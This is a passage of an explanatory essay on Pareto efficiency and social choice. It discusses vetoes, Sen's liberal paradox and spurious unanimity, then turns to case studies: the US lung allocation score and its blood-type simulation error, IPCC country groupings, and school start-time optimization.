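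This partly supports the adviser, because anyone who wants to treat people equally and keep Arrow's other conditions must accept the adviser's position. But that position also lets any one person prevent the group from reaching a judgement. For example, the strong Pareto rule does not rank even the burning of Rome against Rome not burning, because Nero enjoyed the fire.

### What a veto protects

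A group that leaves its options unranked still has to decide what to do, and the region will have some river plan whether or not it can rank the plans. Suppose it may switch freely between plans it has not ranked. It could then move from M to P, and later from P to N, without ever moving to a plan it ranks below the current one. It would end up with N even though everybody prefers M.

Allowing a change only if it makes nobody worse off is a safeguard, but the result then depends on which plan the region already has.

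| Current plan | Changes that nobody blocks | Changes that a majority prefers |
|---|---|---|
| N | M | P, Q, R, M |
| M | None | P, Q, R |
| P | None | Q |
| Q | None | R |
| R | None | P |

If the region starts at N, the farmers block Q, the city blocks R and the fishers block P, because each group would fall from 40 to 10 under the plan it blocks. Only M can pass, and M loses a majority vote to each of P, Q and R. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off may be happy with that.

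But this depends on N being tolerable. If the current plan gave everyone 5 points, P, Q, R and M would all be Pareto improvements on it, and whichever the group adopted first would be permanent.

If the region starts at P, nothing can change. The fishers stay at 10, and a new plan that gave them 80 more points would fail if it left the farmers even one point worse off. The fishers also have a veto, but it is useless to them because it only blocks plans worse than the one they already like least, while the farmers' veto preserves the plan they like best. Equal vetoes therefore differ greatly in value, depending on how the region came to have its current plan.

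People sometimes want this protection, for example when a veto keeps a majority from flooding a village to supply a city with cheap electricity. But if every change can be vetoed, so can changes that would undo an earlier injustice. An adviser who treats P and Q as unranked and allows no change without unanimous consent has, in practice, sided with the farmers.

### Weaker vetoes

Gibbard called his oligarchies "vastly unsatisfactory" in a second paper from the same period, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (Gibbard 2014). In a passage that Duddy and Piggins quote, he wrote that a liberum veto oligarchy is "a terrible way to govern a large group". If the oligarchs are few, they can ignore everyone else, and if they are many, they will rarely agree and decisions will stall at the slightest controversy. *Arrovian juntas* describes the same tradeoff. If each person is independently and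 equally likely to prefer either of two options, three people all agree about one time in four, and twenty people about one time in 500,000.

Duddy and Piggins think vetoes need not be so bad, because a veto can be weak. They let statements such as "the group prefers P to R" be partly true. Under their *proportional rule*, the degree of truth is the share of people who prefer P to R, which is two-thirds in the river example. One dissenter can keep such a statement from being completely true but can't make it completely false. If 99 people out of 100 want a change and the other opposes it, the strong Pareto rule leaves the change and the status quo unranked, while under the proportional rule "the group prefers the change" is true to degree 0.99.

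Whether this works depends on what consistency means for preferences that are only partly true. On a lenient standard, the degree to which the group prefers P to Q must be at least its degree for P over R, plus its degree for R over Q, minus 1. In the river example, those two degrees are both two-thirds, so the minimum for P over Q is one-third. The group just meets it, because only the farmers, a third of the group, prefer P to Q. On a stricter standard, the degree for P over Q must be at least as high as the lower of the other two, and the example fails because one-third is less than two-thirds. Duddy and Piggins proved that weak vetoes are possible only under standards that, like the lenient one, allow two partly true preferences to combine into one that is completely false. Under the other standards, each oligarch again has a full veto.

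This answers Gibbard's complaint that a single dissenter silences the group. It is less helpful to a group that has to act, because someone still has to decide how true a preference must be before the group acts on it. If the region acts on any preference that is at least 60% true, the majority cycle over P, Q and R returns.

A high enough threshold prevents cycles. In a cycle of four options, each voter can agree with at most three of the four comparisons, so the average support for them is at most 75%. If every change needs more than 75%, no such cycle can occur. A town of 100 people choosing among four plans could therefore require 76 votes without giving any individual a veto. But with only three stakeholders, more than 75% means all of them, and with more plans the threshold rises towards unanimity. This fits a general result in Blair and Pollak (1982), *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*.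 When there are more options than people, as with the river's five plans and three stakeholders, any method that avoids cycles and meets Arrow's domain, independence and weak Pareto conditions must give somebody a veto over at least a certain number of pairs of options.

### How efficiency came to look neutral

The belief that Pareto judgements are free of values goes back to Lionel Robbins. In 1932, borrowing the language of value judgements from the sociologist Max Weber, he argued that comparing different people's satisfactions was not scientific. This undermined the older case for redistribution, that a pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. The Pareto criterion survived because, as Econlib explains, unanimity requires neither measuring happiness nor comparing it between people.

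The Pareto criterion survived that objection, but this did not make it neutral, and Robbins does not seem to have thought it did. The economist Philippe Mongin recounts the dispute in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006). Robbins wanted to move welfare economics out of economics and into ethics. G. C. Archibald, one of his followers at the London School of Economics, replied in 1959 that welfare economics was as factual as the theory of unemployment. Abram Bergson, Paul Samuelson and Ian Little took a middle position that became standard. They held that "everybody prefers M to N" states a fact about what people want, while "M is better for society" adds a value judgement. In their view, economists could make a few such judgements as long as they kept them separate from the facts.

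Mongin doubted that economists could easily separate description from value judgement. He imagined polling them, and thought most would deny that "by the Pareto criterion, X is superior to Y" is a value judgement but would disagree among themselves about "competitive markets are efficient". Calling an allocation efficient both describes and praises it. Arrow similarly wrote in 1963 that someone who defines a word that already has favourable connotations is really trying to persuade.

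Economics teaching has often failed to keep science separate from value judgements. Wight (2017), in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency*, looked at eight introductory textbooks. Seven defined efficiency in Pareto's sense, and five of the eight treated it as a matter of science. Robbins himself wrote in 1981 that nothing in scientific economics warranted such judgements about welfare.

Critics object to different parts of the neutrality claim, and Sen's objection is about distribution. He put it most bluntly in 1970, when he wrote that an economy can be Pareto-optimal and still be "perfectly disgusting". This is a good reason not to admire every efficient option, though it doesn't justify refusing a Pareto improvement.

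In *Economics as a moral science*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2013) also questions Pareto improvements. She responds to the economist Gregory Mankiw, who had asked who could possibly object to making some people better off and nobody worse off. She replies that people who think inequality is bad in itself could object if the very rich gain and those living in misery gain nothing. They could also dispute how the economist measures "better off", because a change might satisfy everybody's desires while leaving some people able to do less. Mankiw could reply to the first objection that the poor's resentment is a loss, so the change is not an improvement. But this would not address the objection, since someone can think a distribution unjust without feeling any worse because of it.

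Van Staveren (2007), in *The ethics of efficiency*, traces Pareto efficiency to the utilitarian idea that satisfying desires is what counts and to a strong libertarian principle against harm. The principle rules out redistribution that makes anybody worse off, even if society would gain a great deal. She gives the example of a landowner who keeps fields idle for status while people without land could grow food on them. Taking a field from the landowner would not be a Pareto improvement. She also argues that voluntary exchange doesn't make the existing distribution acceptable, because people with nothing to fall back on will accept almost any terms.

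The definition of efficiency does not itself rule out any change. Leaving the landowner's fields idle and redistributing them may both be efficient. Van Staveren's criticism applies when someone requires that a change benefit everyone, which is how people usually use the criterion in politics.

The best defence of the criterion is that, although it is a value judgement, it is the least contestable one available. Arrow wrote that nobody could dispute it except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Markey-Towler (2017), in *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory*, calls it the least controversial guide for anyone who judges policies by their results. This defence seems right for the move from N to M, because all three stakeholders want the change and an outsider would need an unusual reason to oppose it.

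But Markey-Towler also argues that nearly every real situation is already Pareto-optimal, since people care about so many things that any change will displease someone. He concludes that economists cannot recommend a policy without making a political judgement. "Nearly every" may go too far, because people make mutually beneficial trades every day. But the claim is close to true for public decisions that affect thousands of people, where the Pareto criterion is uncontroversial largely because so few changes satisfy it.

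The defence also doesn't cover the second half of what the adviser said. Respecting unanimity is a separate judgement from refusing to rank options whenever people disagree, and hardly anyone who accepts the first would accept the second in Nero's case. Even the first is open to more doubt than Arrow suggested.

### When everybody agrees to give up a right

In 1970 Sen published a proof that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with respecting personal freedom. His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, then notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

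| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would prefer that no one read the book, but he would rather read it himself, unpleasant as he would find it, than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would rather have Prude read it because he would enjoy Prude's discomfort more.

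Suppose each man has the right to decide what he reads. Prude's preference should then settle the choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, so nobody reading it is better. Lewd's preference should settle the choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, so Lewd reading it is better. But both men prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. Each outcome is worse than one of the others, so the group's ranking forms a cycle.

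Sen's theorem generalises this. If a method must accept all possible preferences, respect unanimity, and give at least two people each the final say over at least one pair of options, it will sometimes produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of the "Paretian libertarian". Barberà (2003), in *A Theorem on Preference Aggregation*, derives Sen's theorem from a single result that also implies Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

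One response is that the men can agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't, which makes both happier than if each had exercised his right. Gibbard developed a version of this in 1974, in which people may waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. This is attractive for ordinary rights, since people give up their free time for wages every day. In Sen's case, though, someone would have to monitor what both men read, and a society that enforced such contracts would not be very liberal.

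The other response is to ignore preferences about other people's private business. Prude does not want to read the book and Lewd does, so if each man considered only his own reading, both would favour Lewd reading it. They both prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd only because each wants to interfere with the other. Someone who discounts meddling preferences can dismiss this agreement, but doing so gives up the Pareto principle in its usual form, which counts preferences whatever the reasons behind them.

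The example also shows a risk in deleting dominated options. Both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so Lewd reading it is off the welfare frontier. An adviser who removed the inefficient options before showing the men their choices would remove the outcome they would reach if each decided for himself.

### When people agree because they disagree

Unanimity can also rest on beliefs that can't all be true. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is greater than five in six. If both are 85% sure of winning, each expects to gain 0.1, and the duel is a Pareto improvement on staying at home.

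No single forecast could justify both men's preferences, since they can't both have more than a five-in-six chance of winning. Whatever the odds, one will gain 1 and the other will lose 5. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't use the men's agreement as a reason for the duel, not that society should forbid it.

Mongin (2015) named this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote eighteen years before it was published. The paper assumes that everyone involved is rational and can explain what they want. Mongin argues that an observer judging for society needs reasons, and that agreement alone doesn't provide them. He thinks the Pareto principle gets its appeal from other ideas that resemble it. One is that a democracy should carry out what its citizens unanimously decide, but people sometimes vote for a candidate they don't prefer. Another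 is that society should do whatever increases everybody's welfare, but a smoker can prefer to keep smoking even if stopping would be better for him.

Mongin concludes that agreement without shared reasons has no moral force, which is probably too broad. When Ben swaps his coffee for Chloe's tea, they agree because their reasons differ, and nobody thinks that makes the swap worse. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) explain the difference in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Tastes cannot be wrong, so trading on different tastes is harmless, but when people trade on incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be making a mistake. Their weaker test accepts a unanimous preference only if some single set of beliefs would justify it for everyone, so it accepts the swap and rejects the duel.

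Spurious agreement can also affect the choice of a voting rule. People who want different outcomes may favor the same rule because their beliefs conflict. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a group choosing a rule for voting on an amendment. The amendment's supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Both sides therefore favor a two-thirds rule, expecting to win, and at least one will be disappointed.

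Repairing the principle is difficult. Suppose society, like its members, must obey expected utility theory. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979, and Mongin later showed more generally, that the full Pareto principle then leads to a dictatorship when people's beliefs differ. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends this kind of impossibility to a wider class of preferences.

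Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the dictatorship by applying a version of the principle only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. Society's scores must then be a weighted sum of individual scores, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its beliefs a weighted sum of individual beliefs. Neither theorem determines the weights. If the two duellists' beliefs count equally, society gives each man a 50% chance of winning, and each man's expected score is −2.

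Even a shared probability can be misleading, because each person may lack information that others have. Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato called this problem *complementary ignorance*, and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) illustrates it with a race between three horses. Two gamblers initially think each horse is equally likely to win. One then privately learns that horse 1 cannot run, and the other learns the same about horse 2. Each now gives horse 3 a 50% chance, so both are indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. But if they pooled what they know, they would know that horse 3 will win. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) notes that the restricted principle forces society to go along with agreements of this kind. The remedy here is for people to share their information before anyone asks what they prefer.

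Sharing information won't always be enough. Rational people with the same evidence sometimes still disagree about what a dam will do to the fish. People may also hold a range of forecasts instead of a single one, and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians with the same range still reach a spurious agreement.

When outcomes are uncertain, the frontier can change with the forecast the analyst uses, even if people's tastes stay the same. If the analyst scores the duel using each man's own forecast, the duel dominates staying at home and is the only efficient option. If the analyst instead gives each man a 50% chance of winning, staying at home dominates the duel. If the analyst gives the first man a 90% chance, the duel is better than staying at home for him and worse for the second man, so both options are efficient.

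## Who decides which options and measures appear on the frontier?

Choosing a forecast is one of several decisions that shape a frontier before anyone sees it. Somebody also has to list the feasible options, choose which outcomes to measure, group the people affected and, once the curve exists, decide which points to highlight. A committee and its analysts made all these decisions when the United States redesigned its system for allocating donated lungs, and they kept unusually detailed records.

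### Measures, options and groups

Imagine that a transplant network is comparing three allocation rules. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Rule | Waiting-list deaths per year | Median distance a lung travels (miles) | Gap in transplant rates between blood types |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 30% |
| B | 90 | 350 | 25% |
| C | 105 | 220 | 5% |

If the analyst measures only deaths and distance, rule C is inefficient, because rule A has fewer deaths and shorter journeys. If the analyst also measures the gap between blood types, C joins the frontier without any change to the rule itself, because it has the smallest gap.

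Adding a measure can remove an option from the frontier only by breaking a tie, so frontiers tend to grow as analysts measure more. If the measures are independent and there are no ties, the chance that one of two options dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two measures, 1 in 32 with six and 1 in 512 with ten. Real measures often rise and fall together, which makes dominance more likely. Still, a frontier may be short only because the analyst left out some measures.

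Adding an option, unlike adding a measure, can remove others from the frontier, as M removes N among the river plans. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has some of the power an agenda-setter has over a vote.

The 	choice of groups determines whose losses are visible. If a reform gives patients with type A blood 100 more transplants and patients with type O blood 40 fewer, it is an improvement when all patients are counted as one group, but not a Pareto improvement when the two blood types are counted separately. If every patient counts as a separate group, almost no reform is a Pareto improvement, because giving a lung to a different patient means that the patient who would have received it does not.

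Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, groups patients by region. When regions pool their waiting lists, fewer organs go to waste because no suitable recipient lives nearby, so every region could gain. But when regions differ, a policy that treats all patients equally often leaves some regions worse off, because it takes too many organs from those with a large local supply. Okada therefore gives a method for finding good policies that make no region worse off by more than a small margin. This limit may be necessary to keep the regions in the pool, but it also means that a patient's chances still depend partly on which region they live in. Someone who thinks only patients matter would not accept a region's loss as an objection to a policy.

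### A score for lung patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. Until 2023 it sorted lung patients into categories and offered each lung to one category after another. Because the categories had firm geographical boundaries, a patient near the donor hospital could get a lung ahead of a much sicker patient further away. In 2018 OPTN decided to replace such categories with *continuous distribution*, in which every patient gets a single score for each available organ and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

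*Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the non-profit organisation that ran OPTN helped OPTN's lung committee design the score. The committee, made up of volunteers from the medical and patient communities, chose six attributes. Each patient gets a rating between 0 and 1 on every attribute, and the score is the weighted sum of these ratings.

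| Attribute | What earns points | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Being likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Post-transplant survival | Being likely to live long after a transplant, up to five years | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biological disadvantage | Having a blood type, height or antibodies that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.2 |
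| Childhood | Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past donation | Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

The list already contains value judgements. For example, points for past donors reward generosity but don't direct lungs to the patients who would benefit most.

To help set the weights, OPTN asked almost 200 volunteers how much the attributes should matter relative to each other. This is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but these volunteers may not think like the public or the patients on the list. The question is also hard to answer well, because someone may feel strongly that urgency matters more than distance without having any idea how changing the weight on distance from 10 to 15 would affect the number of deaths.

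The MIT team proposed that the committee debate outcomes and let software find the weights. Papalexopoulos and colleagues argue that outcomes are easier to think about than weights. They built an interactive dashboard on which a user could set targets for deaths, distance, transplant rates for children, and gaps between groups of patients. The underlying simulator, which replayed the allocation of lungs to real patients from 2009 to 2011, was slow. The team therefore ran it on many randomly chosen sets of weights, fit simple formulas to the results, and searched the formulas instead, so that the dashboard could show results within seconds.

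In one illustration, the user asks for as few deaths as possible, a median distance of at most 200 nautical miles, and a transplant rate for young children no lower than under the existing policy. The dashboard returns a policy that cuts simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. This policy puts weight on urgency, post-transplant survival, distance and childhood, but none on biological disadvantage or past donation, because neither would have helped to meet any of the user's targets. A committee that worked this way would have to remember to set a target for everything it cared about.

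If no policy could meet all the targets, the dashboard searched for the one with the smallest sum of relative shortfalls. This gives the same weight to missing a target for deaths by 10% as to missing a target for distance by 10%. That is a strong value judgment about how much lives matter, but a user could easily mistake it for a technical detail.

### The bend at 10%

The most influential chart plotted waiting-list deaths against median distance. For each limit on median distance, the team found the weights that gave the fewest deaths while keeping the gaps in transplant rates by age, sex, height and blood type no larger than under the existing policy. Some of these policies had the same median distance as the existing one and over 100 fewer deaths a year. The least controversial part of the analysis was its finding that the existing policy was badly inefficient, if the simulation was right.

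The limits on the gaps between groups made the existing policy function much like a disagreement point. A policy that saved many lives but slightly widened the gap between tall and short patients could never appear on the chart. There are good reasons to rule out such policies, but they are moral and political.

The committee still had to pick a point on the curve, and it chose a placement weight of 10%. Papalexopoulos and colleagues report that a weight of about 10% looked like an "inflection point". Lower weights made lungs travel further without significantly reducing deaths, while higher weights shortened the journeys but raised deaths at a significant rate.

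(Strictly, an inflection point is where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. A tradeoff curve with steadily diminishing returns has none. What people usually notice on such a curve is a *knee*, where it turns from steep to shallow.)

The position of a knee can depend on how someone draws the chart. Suppose the number of avoidable deaths is 10,000 divided by the median distance in miles:

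| Median distance (miles) | Avoidable deaths |
|---|---|
| 50 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 50 |
| 400 | 25 |

If the chart uses the same length for one death as for one mile, the curve seems to turn at 100 miles, where it slopes at 45 degrees. If the chart uses four times as much length for a death as for a mile, the turn moves to 200 miles. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve becomes a straight line with no turn.

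Choosing the knee therefore sets how many extra miles of median distance avoiding a death is worth. At 200 miles, one more mile prevents a quarter of a death, so stopping there means that avoiding a death is worth no more than four extra miles. At 100 miles, the limit is one mile. Hardly anyone would defend either figure, and nobody would have to, because charting software normally scales the axes automatically to fill the page.

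Some bends are more meaningful. If an extra mile prevents three deaths on one side of a sharp corner and a hundredth of a death on the other, the corner remains however the axes are stretched. It is also the best choice for everyone whose limit is between a third of a mile and 100 extra miles per death prevented. People who disagree widely could therefore all accept it, and an analyst would be right to point it out. If the lung curve had such a corner near 10%, the committee's choice was easy to defend. But the defence depends on the range of limits, which the committee would have needed to see and discuss. Someone also had to decide how many deaths counted as significant.

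Papalexopoulos and colleagues say that their method turned a potentially contentious conversation into a civil, evidence-based one that ended in consensus. Members may have seen from the chart that they disagreed less than they had thought. Or the labelled bend may have let them agree on a number without saying how many deaths they would accept for shorter flights. Either explanation could account for the civility and the consensus.

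### What the simulation got wrong

The new system began on 9 March 2023 and did well overall. According to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, lung transplants rose by 15.9% in the first three months from the previous three months. The number of patients who left the waiting list because they had died or become too sick for a transplant fell from 52 to 30. After a year, the waiting-list death rate had fallen by 29%, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*.

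But transplants for patients with type O blood fell from 308 to 276 in those first three months. These patients made up about half of the waiting list, and their share of transplants dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%.

Type O patients can only receive lungs from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to anyone. The old system protected these patients by generally offering a lung first to patients with the donor's blood type. The new one dropped that preference and gave hard-to-match patients extra points instead. Blood type had a nominal weight of 5 out of 100, but OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) shows that the rating scale was so steep that type O patients got only 0.455 of those 5 points, less than half a point more than anyone else. Any debate about whether blood type deserved 5% of the score was therefore about a number that had little effect. Under the new system, the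 share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%.

The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because simulations by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses transplant data for the government, predicted that type O patients would get transplants faster under every version of the new system. In July 2023 OPTN discovered that the prediction had failed because the simulation allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type. It had therefore counted transplants for type O patients that no surgeon would perform. The live system did check compatibility, and the mistake did not cause anyone to receive an incompatible lung.

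OPTN changed the points on 27 September 2023. Type O patients got all 5 points, type B patients 2.24 and type A patients 0.30, while type AB patients, who can accept lungs from any donor, still got none. The committee's leaders had looked at eleven scales. One of the runners-up also gave type O patients the full 5 points but gave types A and B more points than the chosen scale did. Its estimated median distance was 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the chosen scale.

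### How many people did the error harm?

The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reported a dispute over how many transplants type O patients had lost because of the error. OPTN had said that they received roughly 35 fewer than expected in the first three months. A University of Colorado team calculated that they had probably lost 138. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that OPTN had left the problem "hidden in plain sight" in the middle of a report. OPTN replied that it had disclosed it properly and that nobody could accurately predict who would have received a transplant under a different policy.

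Part of the difficulty is choosing a baseline. Type O patients had 32 fewer transplants in the first three months than in the three months before. But the total number of transplants had grown, and if type O patients had kept their 45.8% share, they would have had about 357, which is 81 more than they got. With the same data, using their old share as the baseline instead of their old number more than doubles the estimated shortfall.

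Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, used a third comparison, estimating what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start. Over about six and a half months, type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants (95% confidence interval 35 to 81). This measures the harm against the corrected policy, so it doesn't count any disadvantage that the correction left in place.

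| Blood type | Change in transplants under the corrected points | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | About 0 | About 0 |

Lyden and colleagues estimated about 105 total deaths with or without the correction. They held the total number of transplants fixed in this calculation, but not the number of deaths. They call the analysis exploratory, and it assumes that the donor pool did not change in ways that would distort the comparison.

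These figures help to separate the modelling error from the value choices. The forecast that type O patients would gain was false. We can call this a mistake without a theory of fairness, because the committee itself wanted to improve access for patients who were hard to match. But the correction was not a Pareto improvement for the four blood groups. It moved transplants from types A and B to type O and saved no lives overall on this estimate, so the case for it rests on fairness. With a perfect simulation, the committee would have known in 2021 what each scale would do, but it would still have had to decide how much type A patients should give up.

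### Better off and further behind

Lyden and colleagues found that the correction raised the transplant rate of type O patients by 29%, but the new rate was only about half of what similar type A patients had before the correction.

The committee returned to the subject on 14 October 2025 and compared the two years after the correction with the two years before continuous distribution. The OPTN (2025) minutes record that transplant rates had risen for every blood type and waiting-list death rates had fallen significantly for types O and B. But the other types' transplant rates had risen more than type O's, so the gap had widened. The reform was therefore a Pareto improvement if we judge it by each blood group's transplant rate, but a step backwards if we judge it by equality between the groups.

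A committee member asked which weight on blood type would do most to even out the percentage of patients who get a transplant, how long they wait, and the transplant rate. The analyst replied that the committee could consider how to combine the three measures. When the analysts kept the weight at 5% and adjusted the scale to equalise transplant rates, type A patients lost all their points and type O patients gained only a little. The analyst thought equalising something else might help type O patients more.

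Another member asked whether the committee had ever considered reserving type O lungs for type O patients. The chair said it had not. The earlier comparisons had therefore left out an option that is simple to describe and bears directly on the problem. It might well be a bad option, since it would turn away very sick patients of other blood types, but the committee had not tested it.

Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, review the early evidence on the new system and find more transplants, fewer deaths on the waiting list and apparently better access for short patients, women and some patients with many antibodies. Patients with type O blood and those who are hardest to match because of their antibodies still do worse. Lungs also travel much further than they used to. In the OPTN/SRTR report for 2024, the distance was at least 500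 miles for more than half of transplants.

### From 10% to 15%

Distance then led to a new dispute. The local organisations that recover organs are supposed to offer them to patients in order of score, but in 2024 they skipped patients when placing about 15% of lungs. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) associated the practice with medically complex lungs going to less urgent patients. The federal agency that oversees OPTN noted that skipping had increased after the 2023 reform and suspected that the new lists were too hard to work through. The first 25 patients on a typical list now came from about 15 hospitals instead of 8. One committee member estimated that getting through the top 20 could take 11 hours.

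In October 2025 OPTN's board asked the lung committee to make allocation simpler. The committee therefore had to weigh simplicity, measured by distance and by the number of hospitals near the top of the list, against deaths and fairness. Simulations for a meeting on 30 October suggested that a higher placement weight, with the existing distance scales, would shorten journeys but probably increase deaths and widen the gap between blood types (OPTN, 2025).

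On 17 November the committee looked at three new ways of turning distance into points. The one with a 15% placement weight cut the median distance by about 100 nautical miles and the number of hospitals among the first 25 patients to 14. Simulated deaths rose slightly, though within the margin of error. Several members doubted that the policy caused the problem, because skipping had recently declined without a rule change. According to the OPTN (2025) minutes, twelve members recommended leaving the weight alone while OPTN monitored the trend. The vice chair then asked which of the three new versions they would pick if they had to, and nine chose the 15% version and three abstained.

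Three days later the board adopted that version by 30 votes to 2. The OPTN (2025) summary of the board's meeting lists as a key finding that deaths rose once the placement weight went above 15%. The earlier chart had shown a significant rise in deaths once the weight went above 10%. The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the later simulations used different distance scales and newer data. But the difference makes it hard to treat either number as a natural boundary between acceptable and unacceptable tradeoffs. The list the board chose from also left out the committee's first preference.

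The change took effect on 7 May 2026. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), the extra five points came proportionally from all the other attributes. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 patient groups, had objected that the board had overridden unanimous expert advice without clear public communication, and that this would hurt the patients who are hardest to match. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington asked OPTN to suspend the change.

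In a public comment included in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution, partly withdrew his earlier criticism. He now thought that a higher placement weight might discourage hospitals from keeping patients on the list until they were extremely ill. Deaths on the waiting list might rise for a while, but patients might live longer from the start of their disease, an outcome the standard measures leave out. If he is right, the simulations compared the policies on the wrong outcome. The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

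OPTN had planned similar systems for other organs, and *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes how the MIT team extended its work to kidneys, pancreases, hearts and livers. The kidney committee's July minutes list its continuous distribution project as "paused" (OPTN, 2025), and that November the board was still discussing what the lung decision meant for restarting work on other organs.

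### Mapmakers for the climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, faced similar problems with many more options. The economist Ottmar Edenhofer co-chaired the group that wrote its 2014 report on cutting emissions. In the journal *Science* that year, he and Jan Minx described the scientists as mapmakers and the governments as navigators. The scientists would chart the possible routes and where they led, and the governments would choose one. Edenhofer, who did not claim that the maps could be free of values, wanted scientists to show how different values led to different routes, so that people could reconsider their goals when they saw what achieving them would involve.

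The report drew on about 900 scenarios for reducing emissions, which were still only a selection of the possible routes. Most came from models that calculate the cheapest way to reach a target. To benchmark costs, the report used scenarios in which every country starts cutting emissions immediately and faces the same carbon price, which no one expected to happen. Many of the routes that limited warming to 2°C also relied on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, although hardly anyone was doing this at scale. The social scientists Silke Beck and Martin Mahony later argued that the scenarios had helped make this technology seem a legitimate part of climate policy. Leaving it out would also have had political effects, because the 2°C target would have looked much harder to reach.

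The sharpest dispute was about how to group countries. In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the report's summary line by line. The draft included figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income classes and showed emissions growing quickly in upper-middle-income countries, a class that included China. Some governments objected, and the figures were removed from the summary but stayed in the full report.

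The grouping mattered to the objectors because the 1992 climate convention divides countries into developed and developing ones and puts most of the obligations on the first group. Governments were negotiating the agreement they would reach in Paris in 2015, and a chart by income suggested a new dividing line that could put fast-growing economies on the side with more obligations. Charts that showed each country's total emissions since 1850, or that assigned the emissions from making goods to the countries that buy them, could be accurate too, but they would have drawn attention to Europe and the United States instead.

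Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who helped write the report, responded in *Science* with an article on the political implications of presenting data. One remedy is to print several groupings side by side, which at least shows readers that the pattern depends on the grouping. This takes more space, and someone still has to choose which groupings to include, but it would have given governments more information than the summary they approved. That summary kept its global totals, which show how fast emissions are growing but not which countries account for the growth.

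## What happened when school districts used computed tradeoffs?

School districts in the United States face a similar problem when they set school start times. If schools start at different times, one bus can serve up to three of them in a morning, so the district needs fewer buses. But most parents want a start time that is neither early nor late, and only some schools can have one. Boston in 2017 and San Francisco in 2021 used optimization software from overlapping research teams to work out which timetables were possible and what they would cost. San Francisco's timetable took effect, but Boston withdrew its own 15 days after publishing it.

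### How Boston computed a timetable

Boston had hardly changed its school start times since 1990. The policy it adopted that year sorted schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and required the groups to swap times every five years, but nobody enforced the swaps. By 2017 about 74% of high school students started before 8 a.m. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends starting at 8:30 or later, because teenagers' body clocks keep them from falling asleep early. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in poorer ones.

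Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT and two of his doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, had already redrawn the district's bus routes, which took 50 buses off the road. Start times were harder. Even with only three possible times, 125 schools have about 4 × 10⁵⁹ timetables, far too many for a computer to try them all. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe a shortcut:

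1. Give each school a cost for each possible start time, such as the number of high school students who would start before 8 a.m.
2. Give each pair of schools a cost for each pair of times. This is low when a bus can finish one school's run just in time to begin the other's.
3. Choose a weight for each of the district's goals and add up the weighted costs.
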